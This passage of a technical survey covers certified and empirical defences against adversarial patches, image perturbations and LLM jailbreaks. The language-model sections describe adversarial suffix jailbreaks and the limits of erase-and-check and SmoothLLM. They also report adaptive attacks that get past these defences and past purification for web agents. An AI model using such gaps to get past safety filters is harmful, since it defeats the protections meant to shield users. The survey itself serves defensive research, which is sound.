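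2. Otherwise, find the most common answer and look at each mask that gave a different one. Keep that mask in place, add every mask in the set as a second mask, and classify each result. If all these two-mask answers agree, return the answer they agree on.
3. If no dissenting mask passes this test, return the most common answer from step 1.

The second round is necessary because masks that leave the patch visible may outvote the mask that hides it. *Minority Reports*, an earlier masking defence, raises an alarm instead of choosing an answer when the answers differ, so an attacker can stop it from answering whenever they like.

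### Why no patch can change a certified answer

PatchCleanser certifies an image if the classifier labels the clean version correctly under every pair of masks, including each mask paired with itself. Masks A, B and C make six pairs: AA, AB, AC, BB, BC and CC.

Suppose a picture of a dog passes this check, and an attacker then puts a patch on pixels 5–6, which only C covers. With C in place, the attacked picture is identical to the clean picture under the same masks. The classifier must therefore answer "dog" for C alone, for AC and for BC. At worst, the attacker controls the answers for A, B and AB. A wrong answer would have to come from one of the three steps:

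- In step 1, all three masks would have to agree on the wrong answer, but C gives "dog".
- In step 2, a mask that leaves the patch visible, say A, would have to give "cat" with every second mask. But adding C hides the patch and gives "dog", so A fails the test.
- In step 3, the most common answer would have to be wrong. C would then be a dissenter, and since CA, CB and CC all give "dog", step 2 would already have returned "dog".

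The same argument works for any patch position and any set of masks in which at least one mask covers each possible position. It assumes only that the classifier gives the same output for the same image. The certificate involves no sampling, so it has no error probability like the 0.001 in smoothing, but it is conservative, as smoothing is.

A grid of 36 masks gives 36 × 37 / 2 = 666 pairs to check. The check compares the model's answers with the true label, so Xiang and colleagues use it to measure certified accuracy on labelled test sets and do not promise correct answers for individual images in deployment. Even without a label, agreement among all the pairs would prove that the answer is stable.

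### Accuracy on ImageNet

The main test used a ViT that classifies 84.8% of ImageNet images correctly without a defence. With PatchCleanser, clean accuracy was 83.9%, and certified accuracy against a patch covering 2% of the pixels was 62.1%. The best earlier defence had a certified accuracy of 26.0%.

These headline figures are not strictly training-free, because Xiang and colleagues had fine-tuned the classifier on pictures with two randomly placed masks, a step they call optional. With the published model unchanged, clean accuracy was 83.6%, which is 1.2 percentage points lower, and certified accuracy was 59.4%, which is most of the fine-tuned model's figure.

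The loss of accuracy is small because a mask leaves the rest of the picture untouched, whereas Gaussian noise disturbs every pixel and usually reduces accuracy more. Most photographs remain recognisable with 8% of their area hidden. An occasional mistake under one mask also does little harm on a clean image, because it changes the final answer only if the same mistake persists under every second mask or if wrong answers are the most common in the first round.

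Certified accuracy is much lower than clean accuracy because a single wrong answer among the 666 pairs loses the certificate. An experiment on 1,000 ImageNet pictures suggests that few safe images go uncertified. Patches optimised against the undefended classifier reduced its accuracy to 0% and PatchCleanser's to 69.9%. Certified accuracy on these pictures was 63.6%, so PatchCleanser's accuracy under the worst attack is between 63.6% and 69.9%.

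### Does it work with any classifier?

The proof holds for any classifier, but the defence can certify few images if the classifier cannot recognise partly hidden objects. Xiang and colleagues measured the effect of fine-tuning classifiers on masked images for several datasets, including SVHN, which contains photographs of house-number digits.

| Dataset and patch size | Classifier | Clean, without masked training | Certified, without | Clean, with masked training | Certified, with |
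|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 2% | ViT | 83.6% | 59.4% | 83.9% | 62.1% |
| ImageNet, 2% | ResNet | 81.1% | 41.6% | 81.6% | 53.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 2.4% | ViT | 97.9% | 77.5% | 98.7% | 89.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 2.4% | ResNet | 94.3% | 39.4% | 97.8% | 78.8% |
| SVHN, 2.4% | ViT | 96.3% | 18.4% | 97.8% | 71.7% |
| SVHN, 2.4% | ResNet | 96.6% | 0.9% | 96.9% | 65.3% |

Without masked training, the ResNet on SVHN had a clean accuracy of 96.6% but almost no certificates. A mask can hide the part of a digit that distinguishes it from another, or the digits that distinguish a speed limit of 30 from one of 80. In *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026) applied PatchCleanser to two normally trained classifiers of German traffic signs and certified only 1.7% and 4.8% of the images. For the weaker classifier, each of the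 four central masks caused errors on 50–59% of signs, and none of the 651 speed-limit images was certified.

In this setting, patches designed against the undefended ResNet-50 reduced its accuracy to 76.6%, and adding PatchCleanser reduced it further to 74.6%. Saxena and colleagues then trained the classifiers on signs covered by random pairs of the defence's own masks, choosing central masks more often. Certified accuracy rose to 53.5% and 60.0%, but the ResNet-50's clean accuracy under the defence fell from 96.1% to 93.7%. They trained each model once and tested on 2,000 images, but the gains are far too large to be due to chance. Their baseline had no masked training, so the comparison does not show that their choice of masks is better than ordinary random masking.

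In *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches*, Saha, Yu and colleagues (2023) argue that random training masks are often too easy, so the classifier still fails on some pairs of masks that leave enough of the object visible. Their method, Greedy Cutout, finds the mask that most confuses the classifier, then the second mask that confuses it most when added to the first, and trains the classifier on the image with both masks applied. This takes 71 predictions per image, instead of the 666 needed to try every pair, and a faster variant takes 26. On ImageNet with a 3% patch, the faster variant raised a ViT's certified accuracy from 58.1% to 62.3% but lowered its clean accuracy from 83.1% to 82.0%. Training on random masks from the defence's own set raised certified accuracy only to 58.3%.

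Training does not help when a mask hides the whole object. Xiang and colleagues found that certified accuracy was generally higher for larger objects and ranged from 4% for some ImageNet classes to 100% for others, including hamsters.

### One patch of known size

The guarantee depends on the defender's estimate of the patch's size and shape. If the real patch is larger or has a different shape, there may be no mask that covers it completely, and the proof no longer applies. Xiang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and recommend estimating on the large side. When they assumed a patch with four times its real area, clean accuracy hardly changed, though certified accuracy fell. Certified accuracy also falls as the permitted patch grows. On ImageNet, it was 46.1% for a patch 64 pixels wide and 20.5% for a patch half as wide as the image.

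The defence can cover other shapes and several patches, but with lower certified accuracy. Six mask shapes together cover every rectangle of up to 1% of the pixels, from long strips to squares. On 500 ImageNet pictures, certified accuracy was 49.8% against all these rectangles, compared with 68.2% against a 1% square alone. For two patches, each element of the mask set must combine two masks, and certification must check up to four masks at once. Certified accuracy against two 1% squares was 45.8%, compared with 63.2% against one 2% square.

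### Attempts to reduce the number of predictions

PatchCleanser needs 36 predictions for one image even when they all agree, and an attack can make it need hundreds more. *PATCHCURE* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) reduces this computation by masking the network's internal features instead of the image. The first part of the network runs once, and only the rest runs for each mask.

This works only if the patch cannot affect all the features. PatchCURE therefore restricts the first part of the network so that each feature depends on a limited region of the image, called its receptive field. Along one dimension, a patch of width p can affect at most

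⌈(p + r − 1) / d⌉

features, where r is the width of the receptive field, d is the distance between neighbouring receptive fields, and the brackets mean rounding up. Double masking then covers the affected features just as it would cover pixels, and the same proof applies.

The designer can choose how much of the network to run only once. The table shows two versions of PatchCURE against a 2% patch on ImageNet.

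| Defence | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Images per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended ViT | 83.7% | – | 191.7 |
| PatchCURE, fastest ViT version | 78.3% | 44.2% | 189.9 |
| PatchCURE, split halfway | 81.8% | 47.5% | 34.4 |
| PatchCleanser | 82.5% | 61.1% | 2.1 |

The fastest version of PatchCURE runs at almost the speed of the undefended model but certifies 17 percentage points fewer images than PatchCleanser. It also requires training, because the restricted network has to learn to classify with its new structure. PatchCURE still requires an estimate of the patch's size and shape.

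*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) criticises PatchCleanser because its worst-case computation grows with the square of the number of masks. The PatchCleanser paper already offers a partial answer, a variant in which masks that produce conflicting predictions compete in pairs. This variant needs computation that grows only in proportion to the number of masks, and it has the same certified accuracy but slightly lower clean accuracy.

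CertMask uses a single round of masking in which at least six masks cover every possible patch position. It returns a class that receives exactly six votes, or the most common class if none does. Its reported certified accuracy on ImageNet is 75.5% for a 2% patch, but the theorems establish only how many masks are needed for coverage, not that the voting rule returns the right class. Suppose six masks hide the patch and give the correct class, "dog", one other mask also gives "dog", and all the rest give "cat". No class then has exactly six votes, so the rule returns "cat". The theorems do not exclude this case, so the 75.5% should not count as certified accuracy in the same sense as PatchCleanser's 62.1%. CertMask's saving in computation is also doubtful, because the paper's formula gives 42 × 28 = 1,176 masks for this setting, more than PatchCleanser's 666 pairs.

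### Images with several objects

PatchCleanser returns one class per image, but many systems have to list everything in a scene. *PatchDEMUX* (Jacob, Xiang and Mittal, 2025) treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question and applies an existing certified defence to each one. When that defence is PatchCleanser, all the classes can use the same masked predictions, so 80 classes need not take 80 times as much computation.

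Certifying each class separately is too pessimistic when there is only one patch. Suppose a picture contains a dog, a bicycle and people, and each class is vulnerable to a patch in some position, so none can be certified separately. If the dog and the bicycle are vulnerable only at the bottom left and the people only near the top, a single patch cannot affect all three. PatchDEMUX finds the position where a patch could make the classifier miss the most classes, here two, and certifies that the classifier will still find at least one.

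Jacob and colleagues tested the method on MS-COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes, with a 2% patch and a ViT fine-tuned on masked images. They measured average precision, a score out of 100 that is higher when a model finds the objects present without reporting absent ones. On clean images, the undefended model scored 91.1 and the defended model 85.3. The guaranteed score under attack was 41.8 with separate certificates and 44.9 when the calculation accounted for the patch's position. Jacob and colleagues attribute the large gap between clean and certified scores to PatchCleanser's sensitivity to hidden objects, which matters more in MS-COCO because many of its objects are small.

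## Certificates for language and vision-language models

PatchCleanser tries masks in every position until one hides the attacker's patch. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, apply a similar idea to text by deleting tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model reads. They aim to stop jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer a harmful request it would normally refuse. In one common kind, the attacker adds a string that looks like nonsense to an unchanged request. Few defenders can retrain a large language model, and companies offer many of these models only as an online service, so outsiders may only be able to add a defence around the model.

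### Erase-and-check

Kumar and colleagues' erase-and-check procedure uses a safety filter, a program that labels text as harmful or harmless. To defend against an attacker who can add up to d tokens to the end of a prompt, the procedure runs the filter on the full prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, then without its last two, and so on until it has removed d tokens. If the filter labels any version harmful, the procedure labels the prompt harmful.

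Suppose the filter catches a harmful request P when it is sent alone, and an attacker sends P + α, where α has at most d tokens. When the procedure erases as many tokens as α contains, it recovers P, so it labels P + α harmful. This proof holds for any filter and any such α. It also covers tokens added elsewhere, as long as the procedure erases tokens from the corresponding positions.

The certified share of harmful requests is therefore the share that the filter catches when nobody attacks. Kumar and colleagues used an off-the-shelf Llama 2 model as a filter by instructing it to answer "harmful" or "not harmful". It caught 92% of the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, a standard test set, so the certified figure is 92% for every d. Llama 2's answers vary from run to run, so the 92% is an average over many runs. A second filter, based on the small language model DistilBERT, caught all 120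 test requests. This filter is not training-free, because they fine-tuned it on other requests from the same set.

A filter that labelled every text harmful would have a certified figure of 100%, so the share of harmless prompts that pass matters just as much. The procedure refuses a harmless prompt if the filter wrongly flags even one of its shortened versions. For example, "How do I kill a Python process?" could look harmful without its last two words. With Llama 2 and d = 20, 97% of 520 harmless prompts passed, but these were easy cases. ChatGPT had written them on topics such as Marie Curie and Halloween, and they averaged only 15 tokens. The result does not show how often the procedure would refuse longer prompts or ones on sensitive subjects.

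The certificate is strong because the method labels a prompt harmful if even one shortened version is flagged. Kumar and colleagues show that a majority vote over the same shortened versions could certify at most d/2 added tokens. They can do without a majority because they only need to stop harmful prompts from passing as harmless, since users have little reason to disguise their own harmless prompts as harmful.

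The number of filter calls depends on where the attacker may add tokens. The table gives the number of shortened versions when the received prompt has 20 tokens and d = 6.

| Where the attacker may add tokens | Growth with prompt length n | Versions to check |
|---|---|---|
| At the end | d | 6 |
| In one block anywhere | n × d | 105 |
| At any positions | n^d | 60,459 |

With the DistilBERT filter on one A100 GPU, checking for a single block of up to 30 adversarial tokens took 0.3 seconds per prompt. Checking for adversarial tokens at any positions took 0.3 seconds for two tokens and 28 seconds for six. Faster variants lose the guarantee because they check only some versions of the prompt.

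The certificate also requires the attacked prompt to contain the original request word for word, so its threat model excludes attackers who reword the request.

### SmoothLLM and its stability assumption

*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) stays closer to randomized smoothing. It makes N copies of a prompt, randomly changes a share q of the characters in each, and runs the language model on every copy. A judge program labels each answer as a jailbreak or not, and the system returns an answer that agrees with the majority. This works because the nonsense strings usually fail after a few random changes. Without the defence, one such attack succeeded 98% of the time against Vicuna and 51% against Llama 2. With more than six copies, SmoothLLM reduced both rates to below 1%.

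The paper also offers a certificate, which rests on a premise about the attack. An added string S is "k-unstable" if the attack fails whenever k or more of its characters differ from S, and works whenever fewer do. Under this premise, the probability α that one altered copy defeats the attack is the probability that at least k characters of S change. Suppose the defence alters M positions in a prompt of m characters, of which m_S belong to the added string. The number of altered positions X that fall within the string then has the distribution

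P(X = i) = C(m_S, i) · C(m − m_S, M − i) / C(m, M),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Summing this from i = k upwards gives α, apart from a small correction for replacement characters that happen to equal the originals. The defence succeeds if at least half the copies defeat the attack, which has probability

Σ C(N, t) · α^t · (1 − α)^(N−t), summed from t = N/2 (rounded up) to N.

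The attacked prompts for Llama 2 averaged 168 characters, 95 of them in the added string. Altering 10% of the characters changes 16 of them. If k is 8, α is about 0.78, and a vote of ten copies defeats the attack with probability 0.99, but if k is 12, α is about 0.09, and the attack almost always succeeds.

The certificate therefore depends on k, which the defender does not know and the attacker can try to increase. Unlike a Gaussian smoothing certificate, which holds for every change within its radius, SmoothLLM's covers only attacks that are as fragile as it assumes. Robey and colleagues call the premise a "simplifying assumption" and support it with measurements of how quickly attacks fail.

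### Evidence against the assumption

Taken literally, the premise is hardly ever true. It implies that no other string of the same length works on the same request unless it is within k characters of S, whereas automated searches can find many unrelated ones. The proof only needs the attack to fail under the random alterations that the defence makes, and Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested this milder version on Llama 2 and Vicuna with 500 harmful requests. Attack success fell quickly as more characters changed, but levelled off above zero. For nonsense strings on Llama 2, with characters altered one by one, the fitted success rate after k changes was

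0.292 · e^(−0.376k) + 0.013.

On this curve, at least about 1.3% of attempts succeed however many characters change. That minimum rose to 4.3% when the defence replaced a block of neighbouring characters. For attacks that work through the meaning of the prompt, the success rate fell more slowly and levelled off higher, presumably because a sentence with a few typos still means the same. In Robey and colleagues' own tests, SmoothLLM only halved the success rate of one such attack on Vicuna and GPT-4.

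Kumarappan and Mehrotra replace the premise with a weaker one, "(k, ε)-unstable", under which an attack may still succeed with probability up to ε after k or more changes. This multiplies the lower bound on α by 1 − ε. On the curve above, six changes are enough for ε = 0.05. The new premise fits the data better, but the defender must re-estimate k and ε for each combination of model and attack. The analysis also excludes attackers who adapt to the defence. In addition, the fitted rate is an average over many requests, while the voting formula needs the probability for one particular prompt. If the 1.3% comes from a few attacks that survive almost any alteration, extra votes will not stop them. The result is therefore better described as a forecast for known attacks than as a certificate.

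Tests with adaptive attacks have given mixed results. Robey and colleagues found that their adaptive attacks were no stronger than ordinary ones. In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) later got past SmoothLLM on 32–38% of 50 requests, depending on the model. They counted every answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success, which may overstate the harm.

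SmoothLLM multiplies the number of model calls by N and makes ordinary answers worse. With 5% of characters altered and 20 copies, Llama 2's accuracy on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, fell from 76.7% to 70.3%. A variant answers the unaltered prompt whenever the vote finds no jailbreak, and it matched the undefended model on a test of following instructions. This variant is not covered by the certificate, which assumes that the unaltered attack prompt jailbreaks the model. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) replaces the garbled copies with rewordings that preserve the prompt's meaning, and reports a better balance between robustness and ordinary performance. It adds a trainable network to the smoothing procedure.

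### Smoothing a safety detector without the assumption

Chen and colleagues also work out what random alteration can guarantee without any assumptions about the attack. They smooth a safety detector, which scores a prompt from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful). The smoothed detector averages the scores of many altered copies and labels the prompt harmful if the average reaches a threshold. As with Gaussian noise, the proof relies on finding the worst detector that has the observed average on the original prompt. Because text is discrete, this is a knapsack problem, solved by filling up the observed average with the altered texts that contribute least to the average on the attacked prompt.

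The simplest case is masking, where each token independently becomes a blank with probability β. If the attacker replaces d tokens, the altered copies of the two prompts can coincide only when blanks cover all d positions, which has probability β^d. In the worst case the detector gives every other copy of the attacked prompt a score of 0. An average score of p on the original can therefore fall no lower than

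p − (1 − β^d).

With β = 0.1, replacing a single token can lower the average by 0.9, so no prompt can be certified at a threshold of 0.5. Chen and colleagues set the threshold at 0.000046. For a detector that answers only yes or no, this means labelling a prompt harmful if the detector flags about one in 22,000 of its altered copies. This is close to the rule in erase-and-check, where one flagged copy is enough.

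With that threshold and a million altered copies per prompt, a detector made by instructing GPT-4o was provably robust to an average of 2.0 replaced tokens on 50 harmful requests. With SmoothLLM's character changes, the average was 3.8 characters. Three smaller models averaged 1.0 to 1.9 tokens and 2.3 to 3.2 characters. In a sensitivity check, raising the threshold to 0.1 reduced the average radius to zero. Chen and colleagues used harmless prompts to choose the low threshold, and they acknowledge that this leaves no independent estimate of how many harmless prompts the detector would refuse.

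In a separate setting that imitates added strings, a Llama 3 detector was robust to about 6.4 replaced tokens within a padded region at the end of the prompt. The proof holds for any detector, but the attacks it is meant to stop add 20 tokens in the same paper, far more than this radius covers.

The radius is small partly because changing a few words can make a harmful request harmless. Chen and colleagues estimated by hand how many tokens an attacker could change before a request might stop being harmful, and the average was 2.1. A detector that kept its answer well beyond that point would label harmless prompts harmful. Erase-and-check has the same problem with added text. Adding an instruction to refuse and explain the danger can make a harmful request harmless, but the procedure must still label the prompt harmful if the filter catches the original request.

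### Sorting free-text answers into classes

A vision-language model takes an image and a text prompt and writes an answer. Gaussian noise works for the image, but the smoothing theorem applies to votes among classes, and the model may word its answer differently every time. In *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025) therefore pass each answer to an oracle, a second model that sorts it into a class. The classes can be "harmful" and "harmless", the commands that a robot accepts, or groups of answers with the same meaning. For each vote, they add fresh noise to the image and keep the text prompt fixed.

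With a fixed list of classes, the vision-language model and the oracle together form an ordinary classifier, so the smoothing theorem applies no matter how inaccurate the oracle is. The theorem guarantees the oracle's majority label, but concluding that most of the answers are actually harmless requires a further assumption about the oracle's errors.

Seferis and colleagues assume that there are two classes and that the oracle mislabels answers from each at the same rate ε, below one half. If the true share of harmless answers is p, the share that the oracle labels harmless is

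q = p(1 − ε) + (1 − p)ε, which gives p = (q − ε)/(1 − 2ε).

If q is above one half, p is at least q. For example, if q is 0.8 and ε is 0.1, p is 0.875. Such mistakes only make the vote look closer than it is, so the defender can use the ordinary radius without knowing ε.

This result requires the oracle to have equal error rates on harmful and harmless answers; a low overall error rate is not enough. Suppose that only 45% of the answers are harmless, and that the oracle labels all of these correctly but also labels 20% of the harmful ones harmless. It then labels 0.45 + 0.55 × 0.2 = 56% of the answers harmless. With enough samples, the procedure would certify "harmless" although most answers are harmful, even though the oracle's overall error rate is only 11%.

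Grouping answers by meaning can also violate the smoothing theorem's requirement that the base classifier have no memory. The oracle compares each new answer with the earlier ones, so the groups can depend on the order in which answers arrive. Seferis and colleagues avoid this problem in their proof by assuming that every answer belongs to one of two fixed groups.

Seferis and colleagues tested the harmful-or-harmless version with the vision-language model LLaVA 1.6 on 40 harmful requests, each accompanied by an image, using the language model Gemma 2 as the oracle. At σ = 0.5, the average certified radius was similar to those of image classifiers. The procedure certified nothing for at least one request, because the model gave mostly harmful answers even without an attack. The researchers expect a strong oracle to be nearly perfect but give no measured error rate for Gemma 2. The certificates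 cover only changes to the image, so the threat model excludes attackers who can also edit the text. The researchers regard finding a suitable kind of noise for prompts as an open problem.

### Certifying CLIP for new class names

CLIP, a model from OpenAI, classifies images directly, so it needs no oracle. It turns an image and a set of short descriptions, such as "a picture of a ship", into lists of numbers called embeddings. It then picks the description whose embedding best matches the image's. Users can write new descriptions at any time, and each new set makes a new classifier that needs its own certificates.

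Nirala, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Fast Certification of Vision-Language Models Using Incremental Randomized Smoothing*, avoid most of the repeated work by storing the embeddings of all the noisy copies of an image. These embeddings do not depend on the descriptions, so only the comparison with the text has to be repeated. On ImageNet this made certification for new descriptions about 46 times faster. The votes are the same as in the full procedure, so the guarantee still holds, provided nobody has tuned the descriptions to the stored noise.

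Nirala and colleagues also tried replacing the stored embeddings with random draws from a Gaussian distribution fitted to them, to save storage and time. This was 137 times faster than the full procedure, but it gives no provable certificate because the real embeddings may not follow that distribution. At large radii, the estimate sometimes exceeded the certified value. Lowering the estimated vote share by 1% almost always corrected this in their tests on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but they have no proof that it always will.

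## Cheap robustness claimed without a certificate

Some empirical defences are claimed to provide robustness with little overhead. The evidence for them is robust accuracy, the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly under a particular attack. A stronger attack might cause more errors, so robust accuracy is an upper bound on accuracy under the worst permitted attack, whereas certified accuracy is a lower bound.

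These defences mostly assume a different threat model from randomized smoothing. The attacker may change every pixel value by up to a fixed amount, usually 8 of the 255 brightness steps. On a CIFAR-10 image, the Euclidean length of such a change can reach √3072 × 8/255, or about 1.74, which is well beyond the radii of 0.25 to 1.0 in most certified results. These defences are usually compared with adversarial training, in which a network learns from adversarial examples generated during training. Adversarial training takes a lot of computation and gives no certificate either.

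### Diffusion purification

*Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) introduces DiffPure, which adds some noise to an image, removes it with a diffusion model's reverse process, and gives the result to an ordinary classifier. DiffPure does this once and accepts the classifier's answer, while the certified method of Carlini and colleagues uses the same kind of denoiser but counts the classifier's votes over thousands of noisy copies.

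Nie and colleagues prove that the distributions of clean and adversarial images move closer together as the noise increases, and that the purified image probably stays within a certain distance of the original. Neither theorem rules out a small change that alters the classifier's answer on a particular image, so DiffPure has no certificate. On CIFAR-10, they reported a clean accuracy of 89.0% and a robust accuracy of 70.6% for DiffPure, compared with a robust accuracy of 65.2% for the best adversarially trained network of the same design without extra data.

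Nie and colleagues tested DiffPure with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. Such attacks mostly follow the gradient, which shows how the classifier's error changes with each pixel. Computing the gradient for DiffPure requires working backwards through every denoising step, and storing all the steps takes too much memory. They therefore used the adjoint method, which recovers the gradient by solving a second equation and is accurate only if the numerical errors are small.

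Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, found that computing gradients with the adjoint method had weakened the attack. They approximated the denoising process with fewer steps so that they could compute gradients through it directly. Their attack was projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly takes a small step that raises the classifier's error and trims the change back to the permitted size. They averaged the gradient over 20 random purifications. Robust accuracy under PGD fell to 46.8%, from 74.4% with adjoint gradients. Under AutoAttack with the direct gradients it was 63.6%, so the choice of attack also mattered.

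Later evaluations, including *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) and *ADBM* (2024), used exact gradients. In *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, Du, Hill and Cai (2026) save only the image from each denoising step and recompute the rest during the backward pass. This roughly doubles the time but keeps memory use constant.

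| Evaluation of DiffPure on CIFAR-10 | Gradients | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues, 2022 | adjoint method | 70.6% |
| Lee and Kim, 2023 | through a shortened process | 46.8% |
| *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, 2024 | exact | 56.0% |
| *ADBM*, 2024 | exact | 45.8% |
| Du and colleagues, 2026 | exact | 41.8% |

All the later figures are well below the original claim and below the 65.2% for adversarial training, though they do not fall steadily because the evaluations differ in their attack settings and test images. On ImageNet, with changes of up to 4 brightness steps, Du and colleagues measured 22% for a purified ResNet-50, compared with the 40.9% that Nie and colleagues had reported. The newer figure comes from only 100 images.

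Later measurements have agreed much better with DiffPure's results for changes of Euclidean length up to 0.5. Nie and colleagues reported 78.6% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, Lee and Kim measured 79.5%, and Du and colleagues 77.7%. The certified method of 2022 guarantees 63.0% at that radius, with a different classifier.

### How many tries the attacker gets

DiffPure's answer depends on random noise, so the same image may fool it on one attempt and not on the next. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *DiffHammer*, point out that testing each adversarial image once underestimates the risk from an attacker who can resubmit it. If the classifier gets an adversarial image right 80% of the time, the chance of at least one error in ten attempts is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%.

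Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, count an attack as successful if any of several purifications leads to a wrong answer. They also fixed errors in earlier gradient code. With both changes, robust accuracy fell below 17.19%. Their success criterion is harsh, since an unaltered picture submitted ten times also has ten chances of being misclassified. Du and colleagues instead average the classifier's output over 50 purifications, which probably explains much of why their figure is higher, at 41.8%.

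Flawed testing can also make an attack look too strong. Du and colleagues tested adversarial images from *DiffAttack* (2023), an earlier attack on purification, across 50 purifications and found a robust accuracy of 61.6%, compared with the published 46.9%.

Purification is supposed to work because a diffusion model turns any input into a natural image of the right class. Kassis and colleagues argue that the diffusion model is itself a network that an attacker can manipulate, so an attack using exact gradients steers it towards images that the classifier gets wrong. Their argument does not affect the certified method, whose proof holds for any denoiser.

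A majority vote over several purified copies helped somewhat, but Kassis and colleagues defeated it too, using smooth changes spread across neighbouring pixels. In *TARO* (2026), the same kind of attack reduced both a version of DiffPure and one-step denoising to 0.0%. That result does not refute the certificates for one-step denoising. The attack limits how different the image looks, not the Euclidean length of the change, so the altered images may lie outside the certified radius.

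New purification defences continue to appear with similar evidence. *PurSAMERE* (2026) reports 69.1% against an attack that replaces the purifier's true gradient with an approximation. In Du and colleagues' tests, DiffPure scored 86.1% against this type of attack, about twice its score under exact gradients, so the new result is weak evidence of robustness. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) does use exact gradients in its main tests.

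Simpler ways of cleaning an input have the same weakness. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested JPEG compression as a protection for AI agents that read web-shop pages. Accuracy was 40.0% when the attacker did not know about the compression and 8.3% when the attack took it into account.

### "Ensemble everything everywhere"

In 2024 Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed "Ensemble everything everywhere", a defence that needs no adversarial training and runs the network only once per answer. They reported a clean accuracy of over 90% and a robust accuracy of 72% on CIFAR-10, and a robust accuracy of 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. These figures were close to the best known or better.

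The defence combines three ideas. It gives the network several copies of the image at different resolutions, each with random noise. It attaches a small classifier to several of the network's internal layers, so that each layer makes its own prediction. Finally, it combines the predictions with a rule called CrossMax:

1. For each layer, subtract the highest class score from all the scores.
2. For each class, subtract the highest score that any layer now gives it.
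3. For each class, keep only the third-highest of the resulting scores, and return the class for which this is greatest.

The rule is meant to stop a few fooled layers from deciding the answer. Fort and Lakshminarayanan also had evidence that attacks could follow the gradient. When they started from a blank image and changed it without limit to make the network classify it as a "cat", cat-like features appeared. Gradients in other robust networks also tend to produce recognisable shapes.

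Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, showed that the gradients were nevertheless misleading for small changes. They plotted the network's error around an image and found a surface full of spikes, so the direction of steepest ascent at one point was little help in finding an adversarial example. Most of the spikes disappeared when they fixed the random noise or averaged over it. CrossMax caused further problems, presumably because its final score for each class depends on one layer at a time.

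They also checked the original attack on a problem with a known solution, by retraining the network's last layer so that every image was certain to have an adversarial example nearby. The attack found it for only 60% of the images, so its failures on the real defence were poor evidence of robustness.

Their own attack used known techniques. The most effective was to attack a copy of the network that used a simple average instead of CrossMax, then test the resulting images on the real defence. They trained the networks with the published code and tested 100 images. The larger networks used for the 72% claim were not public.

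| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack, as in the original tests | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| The same, on the copy without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same, averaging over the random noise | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| The same, with more steps and a different error measure | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Best result per image, including a second attack | 10.9% | 13.6% |

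The first version of this evaluation had a serious error. The attack ran in stages, and each stage measured its change from the previous stage's output instead of from the original image, so the total change could be ten times the permitted size. Fort found the bug, and the figures above come from the corrected version. Zhang and colleagues now recommend saving the adversarial images and checking them with a separate program.

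### MixedNUTS

Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MixedNUTS*, combine two existing classifiers without training either. One is accurate but easily fooled, and the other is robust but less accurate. For each class i, the combined probability is

(1 − α) · g_i + α · h_i,

where g is the accurate classifier's output, h is the robust classifier's output, and α is at least one half. The method sets g to 1 for the accurate classifier's chosen class and 0 for all others. The accurate classifier can therefore add at most 1 − α to a rival class, and the robust classifier's choice wins whenever its lead over the runner-up is greater than (1 − α)/α.

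This works because robust classifiers tend to be more confident when they are right than when they are wrong, even under attack. MixedNUTS enlarges the difference by transforming the robust classifier's raw scores. It first rescales the scores for each image to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each rescaled score z then becomes

s · sign(u) · |u|^p, with u = GELU(z + c),

where GELU is a smooth function that hardly changes large positive numbers and brings most negative ones close to zero. With a negative c and a p above 1, low scores almost vanish and high ones grow.

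For CIFAR-100, the chosen values are s = 0.612, c = −2.14, p = 3.57 and α = 0.986, so the robust classifier needs a lead in probability of about 0.014 to determine the prediction. Suppose its top class has a rescaled score of 3 and all the others are near 0. After the transformation, its lead is only about 0.002, so the accurate classifier determines the prediction. With a top score of 4, the lead is about 0.60, so the robust classifier does.

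| Dataset | Classifier | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Accurate | 98.5% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Robust | 93.3% | 71.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | MixedNUTS | 95.2% | 69.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | Accurate | 91.4% | 0% |
| CIFAR-100 | Robust | 75.2% | 42.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | MixedNUTS | 83.1% | 41.8% |
| ImageNet | Accurate | 86.2% | 0% |
| ImageNet | Robust | 78.9% | 59.6% |
| ImageNet | MixedNUTS | 81.5% | 58.5% |

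MixedNUTS is training-free in that it only searches for four numbers. But all its robustness comes from a classifier that had already been adversarially trained. On CIFAR-100, the mixing raises clean accuracy by nearly 8 percentage points and lowers robust accuracy by 0.9 points.

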